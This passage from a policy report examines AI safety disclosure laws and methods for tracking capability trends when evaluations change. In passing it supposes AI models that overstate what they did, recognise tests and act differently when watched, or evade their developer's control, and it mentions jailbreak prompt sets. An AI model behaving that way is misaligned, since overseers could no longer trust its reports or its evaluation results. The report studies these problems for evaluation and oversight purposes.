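- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
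- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow its own safety framework.

A smaller company with an equally powerful model can therefore comply without publishing a single test result.

A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so labs that already published detailed cards didn't need a new kind of document. The duty also covers models with a limited release, such as Mythos 5.1, because a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to any third party. The exception is access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company might try to claim that exception for a public "experimental" version, but it fits poorly with a service anyone can use.

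Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a lab can probably omit the number of attempts or the prompt without having to mark a redaction.

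Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

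### What the law leaves to the developer

| Duty under SB 53 | What the law fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Ten topics, a yearly review, and published reasons within 30 days of a major change | Capability thresholds, tests and layout |
| State basic facts about a model | Seven items | Layout |
| Summarise catastrophic-risk assessments | Four subjects, the deadline, and the definition of catastrophic risk | Tests, evaluation setup, level of detail, and which results are worrying |
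| Report on a "substantially modified" model | The same contents as for a new model | When a change is substantial |
| Summarise risks from internal use for the state | The recipient, and a default interval of three months | Level of detail, and a different schedule if it is reasonable |

The legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, but the Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Suppose one lab gives its model a short biology quiz with safety filters on, and another tests its model on long laboratory tasks with the filters off. Both labs could report that their models fell below the thresholds they had set themselves, and both summaries could comply with the law.

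The law does fix one important definition, that of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

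This definition partly settles what to compare a model with. A developer can disregard risks from information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It therefore can't dismiss a risk just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information, which Meta's old "uniquely enable" wording might have allowed. But the definition describes a harm rather than a level of ability, so labs still have to decide which test results would indicate that a model could cause that harm.

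Under the rule on modified models, each large developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a change is big enough to need a new report. One lab might report on every noticeable update and another only on major releases, so anyone following a trend would find gaps in the second lab's series even if its models changed just as often.

California has more detailed rules for reporting accidents. Reports of critical safety incidents must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly totals. These could show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but the office will anonymise the data, so readers won't be able to compare labs.

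### The EU's form and its confidential report

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

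The code's transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission presents as an easy way for providers to record the information the Act requires. Its set fields include the model's architecture, size, training data, computing power and energy use. Two labs that complete it will give the same kinds of facts under the same headings, which ordinary model cards rarely do. But the form covers only how a company built and distributes its model and leaves out results from tests of dangerous abilities, and companies don't have to publish it.

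Providers report test results in the EU Model Report, a confidential document sent to the Commission's AI Office. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the report's contents. The provider must describe the model, justify its decision to release it, and explain under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. It must also document its risk assessments, tests and safeguards, and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples would help a regulator see whether a low score came from lack of ability, a refusal or a broken test.

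Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four categories of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation.

This is a more uniform starting point than the labs' own frameworks, which cover different dangers. Signatories still define their own risk levels and choose most of their tests.

The code sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the provider already considers acceptable. In outline, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its July assessment of Opus 5.

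To use the Code of Practice's rule for similarly safe or safer models, a provider has to compare two models on the same benchmarks, and readers need that comparison to follow a trend. But the rule also reduces what the provider has to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and EU Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but similarly safe or safer models are exempt. The public may therefore never see a result showing that risk stayed level.

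| Document | How uniform it is | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | Common topics | Everyone |
| California summary of internal-use risks | Common subject only | Office of Emergency Services |
| Model Documentation Form | Common fields | The AI Office on request; companies that build on the model see part of it |
| EU Model Report | Detailed list of contents and four risk categories | The AI Office |
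| Public summary of the EU Model Report | High-level results and safeguards | Everyone, when the code requires one |
| EU summary of training data | Official template | Everyone |

The only public document here with an official template covers training data, not tests. The AI Office receives fuller accounts of how each lab reached its results, so it can make comparisons that outsiders can't. For example, it could notice that two labs allowed different numbers of attempts at a hacking task. But even with full reports, it can't compare labs on a test that one of them never ran.

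California's regulators also have information that the public lacks. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Under the final law, developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, and these are exempt from public-records requests. This matters because a lab may use a model internally for weeks before publishing its card. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help states compare labs, but it would not help customers or independent researchers do so.

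Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, so their reports to a regulator may be organised quite differently.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2, 2026. Outsiders can't read the EU Model Reports, so they would find it hard to tell whether the AI Office has used its position to make them more alike.

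### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the law close to California's.

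New York and California now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers can presumably use one system card for both states. The matching requirements keep the two laws from making reports diverge, but New York's law, like California's, does not address tests or their setups.

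New York may be able to fill that gap without a new statute. The amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking power, which might extend to the form or minimum contents of a report. So far, the state has concentrated on registration and enforcement. It opened a registration portal for large developers on November 10, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

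Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. Other states could still set different rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* notes that a Michigan bill would cover companies based on their spending, with no minimum for computing power. The foundation, which favours limited regulation, suggests that states follow the same national and international standards when defining frontier models.

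Congress has not passed an equivalent law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 remains in force except where a federal law overrides it.

A federal law might not make the reports more comparable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four duties that recur in American and foreign rules: adopt a safety framework, disclose it, assess dangerous capabilities, and reduce the risks. Congress could require all four and still let each lab choose its own tests.

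### Have the reports changed since January 2026?

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of one lab's reports from before and after SB 53 took effect, but the reports themselves contain some evidence.

Timing has improved since 2025, when Google and OpenAI each released an important model weeks before publishing its report. OpenAI published Astra's card on launch day, as SB 53 now requires. The law gives companies a good reason to publish on time, but it doesn't fully explain why they do, since labs often published cards on launch day before the law existed.

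The clearest sign of legal influence is which dangers companies cover. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion, but the separate framework it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements includes harmful manipulation. In June, xAI replaced its two risk domains with four that match the EU code's list. Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code came out. SB 53 has no harmful manipulation category, so the EU code is the more likely cause. But the timing alone doesn't prove this, and companies can still set very different thresholds under the same heading.

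Disclosure laws have made the labs' lists of dangers more alike, but apparently not their test results. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic published "Cap%" scores on ExploitBench that they had calculated from different numbers of attempts. The level of technical detail hasn't consistently improved either. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview in April had a section on contamination, but its card for Mythos 5 in June did not, although SB 53 covered both releases. xAI removed its numerical thresholds in June, which SB 53 allows because developers have to describe how they define and assess their thresholds but don't have to use numbers.

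### Should the law set a format?

Legislators had a serious reason to leave the details open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the dilemma that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, first outlined this "trust but verify" approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep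 up.

The history of hacking tests supports this argument. SB 53 took almost nine months to pass and three more to take effect. Anthropic changed its set of hacking tests between its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview and its June card for Mythos 5, and again for its September card for Mythos 5.1. If California had required Cybench in 2025, labs would now be reporting perfect or near-perfect scores on a test that no longer separates their best models. They would also have had an incentive to train for the official test, which could make its results a worse guide to real attacks.

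Critics reply that disclosure is of limited use if nobody checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

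California has since moved towards more checking. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. In November, the state government published recommendations that go further but are not yet law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and release.

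An auditor could confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI each calculated its ExploitBench score as described, but the two scores would still not be comparable. Common standards would help more if they covered how companies run and report tests as well as how they manage risk.

The need for flexibility is a strong reason not to name a particular benchmark in a statute, but a much weaker reason not to require a lab to state which version of a test it used, how many attempts it allowed, whether safeguards were on, and what has changed since its last report. These details matter most when the tests change. Published reporting standards already include most of them, so a legislature wouldn't have to invent them.

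Such a list could still become outdated. Reasoning effort, for example, became an important setting only recently. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. The legislature could have the department do the same for the contents of the reports, so that the required fields could change without the law prescribing which tests to run.

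## How can progress be tracked when the tests keep changing?

A full list of changes would show readers where results stop being comparable, but they would still need a way to link the results before and after each change. The simplest way is to run an older model on the new test. Researchers have also put many tests on a common scale, measured difficulty in hours of human work, and used the same internal measure for years.

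### Bridging runs

Suppose a lab reports in spring that its model scored 60% on a hacking test, then reports in autumn that its new model scored 65% on a harder one. The five-point difference understates the improvement because the second test is harder. The lab can measure the improvement with a bridging run, in which it also tests the spring model under the new setup.

| | Old test | New test |
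|---|---|---|
| Spring model | 60% | 45% |
| Autumn model | Not run | 65% |

The spring model scores 15 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the autumn model scores 20 points higher than the spring model on the new test. Comparing the spring model's old score with the autumn model's new score shows a gain of only five points because the new test is harder.

If the lab changed its harness at the same time as the test, it needs one more run to separate the two effects. Say the spring model scored 60% on the old test with the old harness. With the new harness, it scores 66% on the old test and 45% on the new one. The new harness raised the score by six points, and the new test lowered it by 21.

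A bridging run requires a working copy of the older model. Labs have copies of their own models, and their reports often include the previous model's score on a new test, as OpenAI's did for its new biology tests. But if the lab tuned its prompts on the new model, or tested a later version of the old model under the same name, the 20-point gap partly reflects those choices.

The method also fails when the older model scores close to zero or 100% on the new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A lab can get around this by linking each generation to the next through tests of suitable difficulty, but the error grows with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of three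 points, a chain of four links has a standard error of six.

Another option is to keep the task fixed and change only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Results measured in time are easy to interpret, but testing each new model requires a new group of people who haven't seen the task.

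### Putting many tests on one scale

A bridging run doesn't show whether 20 points on the new test are worth more or less than 20 points on the old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by jointly estimating every model's ability and every test's difficulty. The idea comes from school exams, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers.

In the index's equation, a model's expected score depends on its ability C, the test's difficulty D and the test's slope α:

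expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, two models with abilities of 1 and 3 would get these scores:

| Test | Ability 1 | Ability 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 0 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Difficulty 3 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |

The difference in ability is two units in both rows, but it produces a much larger gap in scores on the harder test. A reader who saw only the easy test might think progress had slowed, when the better model had few questions left to get right.

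The slope determines how sharply a test separates models of similar ability. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult tests, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

The index can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Suppose model X scores 73% on test A, and model Y scores 50% on test B. Model Z, in effect the bridging run, scores 50% on A and 27% on B. If both slopes are 1, Z's results mean that B is one unit harder than A. X and Y are then each one unit above Z, so they are equally able despite the 23-point difference in their scores.

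Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. According to Epoch AI, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. A score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how capable the model is.

The units are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, has 158.6, which is 8.6 points above GPT-5 from seven months earlier. Smaller differences are less certain. GPT-5.2 Pro has 155.1 (90% interval 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex has 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). These intervals overlap so much that the data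 don't clearly show which model is better.

### What the index inherits from its data

Model reports supply some of the scores that an index like this needs, mainly on public benchmarks. A lab's private tests could be put on the same scale, because the same models are also run on public benchmarks, but the lab would have to publish enough scores. Anthropic does something similar with its internal version of the index, which outsiders can't reproduce.

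The equation has no term for the evaluation setup. Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses. If a better harness raises a model's score, the rise appears in the index as greater ability. The same gain in percentage points has the largest effect near the top of a test. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 57% corresponds to about 0.3 units of ability, while going from 88% to 95% corresponds to almost a full unit. Using many tests dilutes the effect of one inflated score, but it doesn't help if a lab uses a stronger harness on all of them.

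A single number for ability is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Adding several programming tests to the index would probably raise Anthropic's models relative to Google's, even if no model changed. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low on the index while being very capable in its own field.

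Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but those measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and labs can therefore train models by trial and error. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

Index values also change when Epoch AI refits the model or revises its anchors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives OpenAI's o3 a capability score of 149, while Epoch AI's table gives 147, possibly because the scores come from different editions of the index. The values in a trend line should all come from the same edition, which is easy to do because each refit covers old models as well as new ones.

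### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses almost the same equation as the ECI, but takes the difficulty of a task from how long skilled people need to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

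where h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work unattended. It also hides a lot of variation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was a little over two hours.

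METR's first series, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger task set with more long tasks. METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models from the old series, in one of the best-documented bridging runs.

| | Old series | New series |
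|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's in the old series and 89 times as long in the new one, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the new series measures a slightly different quantity. Without the bridging run, a reader who compared GPT-4's old result with Opus 4.5's new one would have calculated a 38-fold increase, which neither set of tasks supports.

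The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days in both cases. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR didn't re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both trend lines.

METR had also switched its testing software from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. It checked the effect separately by running five models on the old tasks with each program. The horizon for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of these differences could be chance, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small part of the change between the two series.

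### What happened when the tasks ran out again

The larger set of tasks was hard enough for only a few months. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were hard enough to show the model's limit. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

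Near that limit, decisions about the analysis can affect the measured horizon as much as the model does. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If METR had left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon would have been just over seven hours instead of 12. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

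In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to estimate that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. The choice of starting date could therefore account for the difference, so the new figure alone doesn't show that progress has sped up or slowed since January.

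Models did less impressively on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A horizon of 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers doesn't mean that a model can do every research task that would take a person 27 hours.

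The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's estimate of every task's length were twice the true value, every horizon would double, but the ratio between any two models' horizons, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

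An error that grows with task length would not cancel out in this way. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster and make them look easier than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. METR also has the fewest measurements for long tasks. In the January set, people had successfully completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the others.

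Readers can't calculate a time horizon from an ordinary system card, because they would need the model's results on each task and human times for the same tasks, and labs usually publish only a total score. The series therefore depends on METR, which needs at least one to two weeks for each model and doesn't promise to cover every release. A version of METR's results page with a last logged update in May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

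METR's choice of harness can also affect the results. METR first tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, which may be a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex. This gives each model a fair chance to perform well, but part of an improvement between releases may come from a better harness.

### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

A lab can avoid series breaks if it has a measure that never needs replacing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It covers OpenAI's base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Pachocki proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

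The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of a model's perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Lower loss is better, and it has no 100% ceiling like a test score, though it can't fall to zero because some of any text is impossible to predict.

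OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

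The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the trend. METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the data came from a small amount of text, and relays a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. It adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how GPT-4o divides text into tokens. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the text equally well.

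Even a perfect measurement of pretraining loss would not capture improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anyone tracking only the loss would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.

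Techkoll reports that the ECI and METR's own capability index show no break in trend to match the one in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that the mismatch may arise because models also differ in how well they use a long answer or chain of reasoning, and OpenAI's models have improved at this skill and at prediction at different times.

The cause of the acceleration also affects what to expect next. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed its problems, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep section is partly a delayed gain and may not continue. If AI's help with research caused the acceleration, the rate could stay high or increase. The loss record doesn't show which explanation is right, because it contains only results.

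Labs don't routinely include pretraining loss in their model reports, and outsiders generally can't measure it because they have no access to the base models. Anthropic published its own curve two weeks after OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two labs used different texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, not their levels. Comparing the levels would require a shared text that neither lab had trained on and a unit that doesn't depend on tokens, such as loss per character.

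Such a text would have to stay secret from the people who train the models, or it would soon lose its value. Kaplan is also wary of using loss to set limits on AI development. As Lorica summarises the objection, a limit on pretraining would give labs an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

### Why trends in behaviour are harder to measure

These methods all measure ability, and they carry over poorly to measuring honesty, resistance to misuse or how often a model misbehaves. One reason is that a common scale depends on a pattern in which models that pass hard tests usually pass easy ones too, and tests of behaviour may not follow it. A model might stop inventing data but become more willing to overstate what it has done, and an average of the two would hide both changes.

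Misbehaviour is also rare in many tests, so measuring a change in its rate can take far more data than measuring a change in a test score. Suppose a model misbehaves in two of every 10,000 runs and its successor in one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a lab would need about 235,000 independent runs of each model. To detect an increase in a test score from 50% to 60%, it would need fewer than 400 questions per model.

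Success in a capability test is strong evidence that the model has the ability, provided it didn't cheat. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere, because it may recognise the test or act differently in a situation nobody thought to include. A bridging run can't remove this problem, because if the newer model is better at recognising tests, it still has an advantage when both models are run under identical conditions.

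Tests of misuse resistance have to change because attackers change their methods. OpenAI's jailbreak results showed that a fixed set of prompts designed to defeat older models puts those models at a disadvantage when they are compared with newer ones. Testing the old and new models against attackers who adapt to each of them is fairer, but the result then also depends on the attackers' skill and persistence.

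A lab can keep an old model for years, but to repeat an old safeguard test it would also need the old filters and account rules. Outsiders can test only the combination of model, filters and rules that the lab currently offers.

Changes in grading are easier to correct for. If a lab has saved its old models' answers to the same test, it can score them with the new grader and see how much of a change in results comes from the grader. It doesn't need to run the old models again.

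Work on measuring oversight was also less developed at the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year. METR had been publishing time horizons since March, but it was still developing methods to measure how well automated monitors work.

### What outside testers can repair

A third party can remove many of the differences between labs' setups by running every model itself with the same test version, limits and grader. It can also fill the gaps that make a common scale uncertain by testing older models on newer benchmarks and one lab's models on benchmarks that only its rivals have reported.

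Identical conditions don't guarantee models an equal chance, though. GPT-4o and o3 did better with METR's old software than with its new software, so a tester who had used only the old or only the new software would have slightly favoured some models without knowing it. The tester can adjust the harness to each model, as METR does. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, for instance, that METR slightly modified its usual harness for o1 and o1-preview. But the tester then has to judge when each model has had enough help.

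Outside testers make mistakes too, but they can correct them for every model at once. When METR fixed its curves in March 2026, it recalculated the whole series from saved results. A reader who has only the labs' reports can't do this, because a total score doesn't contain the results for individual tasks.

Third parties can't fill some gaps because they can't repeat a private test without the questions or test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. That permission may come with conditions. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR was allowed to disclose that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, but not to publish the evidence itself.

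Companies also withdraw old models, which limits the time available to retest them. Some of the 19 models that METR left out of its new series in January 2026 were no longer available to the public. METR had run the new tasks on an early version of GPT-4 and on o1-preview before OpenAI retired them, but only with the old software.

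## Which shared conventions would be enough to read trends?

Outside testers can't fill every gap, so when developers release a model, they have to publish some of the information needed to read trends. Nine items would probably be enough for a reader to decide whether two scores from a lab's reports are comparable and, if they aren't, to look for a result that links them. Repeating a test would require more information, such as the full prompts, and judging how worrying a score is would require human scores for comparison.

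### The nine items

The first five items come from existing reporting standards. The other four are new as reporting rules, although some labs and testers already follow parts of them.

| Item | Failure it would prevent | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Attributing a change in filters to the model | STREAM, the international network, AEF-1 |
| Test version, subset and number of questions | Treating a score on part of a test as a score on all of it | STREAM for the number of questions, the international network for versions |
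| Harness, effort and attempts | Mistaking a better harness or extra attempts for a better model | Every Eval Ever, the international network |
| Grading method | Mistaking more refusals for more knowledge | STREAM |
| Score with its uncertainty | Seeing a trend in random variation | STREAM |
| Threshold status and its grounds: measured, precautionary or expected | Plotting a suspicion or a forecast as a finding | STREAM asks for a conclusion and its evidence; the three labels are new |
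| Bridging run of the previous model | Losing the series when the test or setup changes | New as a rule; METR does it for its time horizons |
| List of tests added, changed or dropped, with reasons | Overlooking the disappearance of a worrying result | New as a rule; OpenAI already does much of it |
| Dated change log that software can read | Using a number that the lab has since corrected | New in this form; labs publish logs in prose |

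Safeguards belong in the first item because they affect more than tests of dangerous skills. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that their scores differ by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Safeguards against hacking caused the gap, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

The record should also include the date of the safeguards, because they can change while the model's name stays the same. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced that Fable 5 would pass far fewer everyday health questions to another model. Someone who tested Fable 5 on medical questions in July and again in September could have gotten different results even though the model hadn't changed.

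The three labels for threshold status would have made Astra's history easier to follow. In August, the label would have been "precautionary", because OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking. In September, it would have changed to "measured", because OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that Astra met the threshold. Astra's High rating for biology is still precautionary. Anthropic's November decision on automated AI research, which relied on future models, would be labeled "expected".

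The labels would also keep readers from mistaking the CB-1 status of Mythos 5.1 for a measured finding. In the September card, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold for known weapons. Anthropic applies the protections because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as having the ability. The status is therefore precautionary, like that of Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

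OpenAI's biology results show how a bridging run helps readers. The second and third tests below are new in Astra's card, so readers could not use them to see a trend if OpenAI had tested only Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether altered AAV shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
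| Predicting which animals' cells bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
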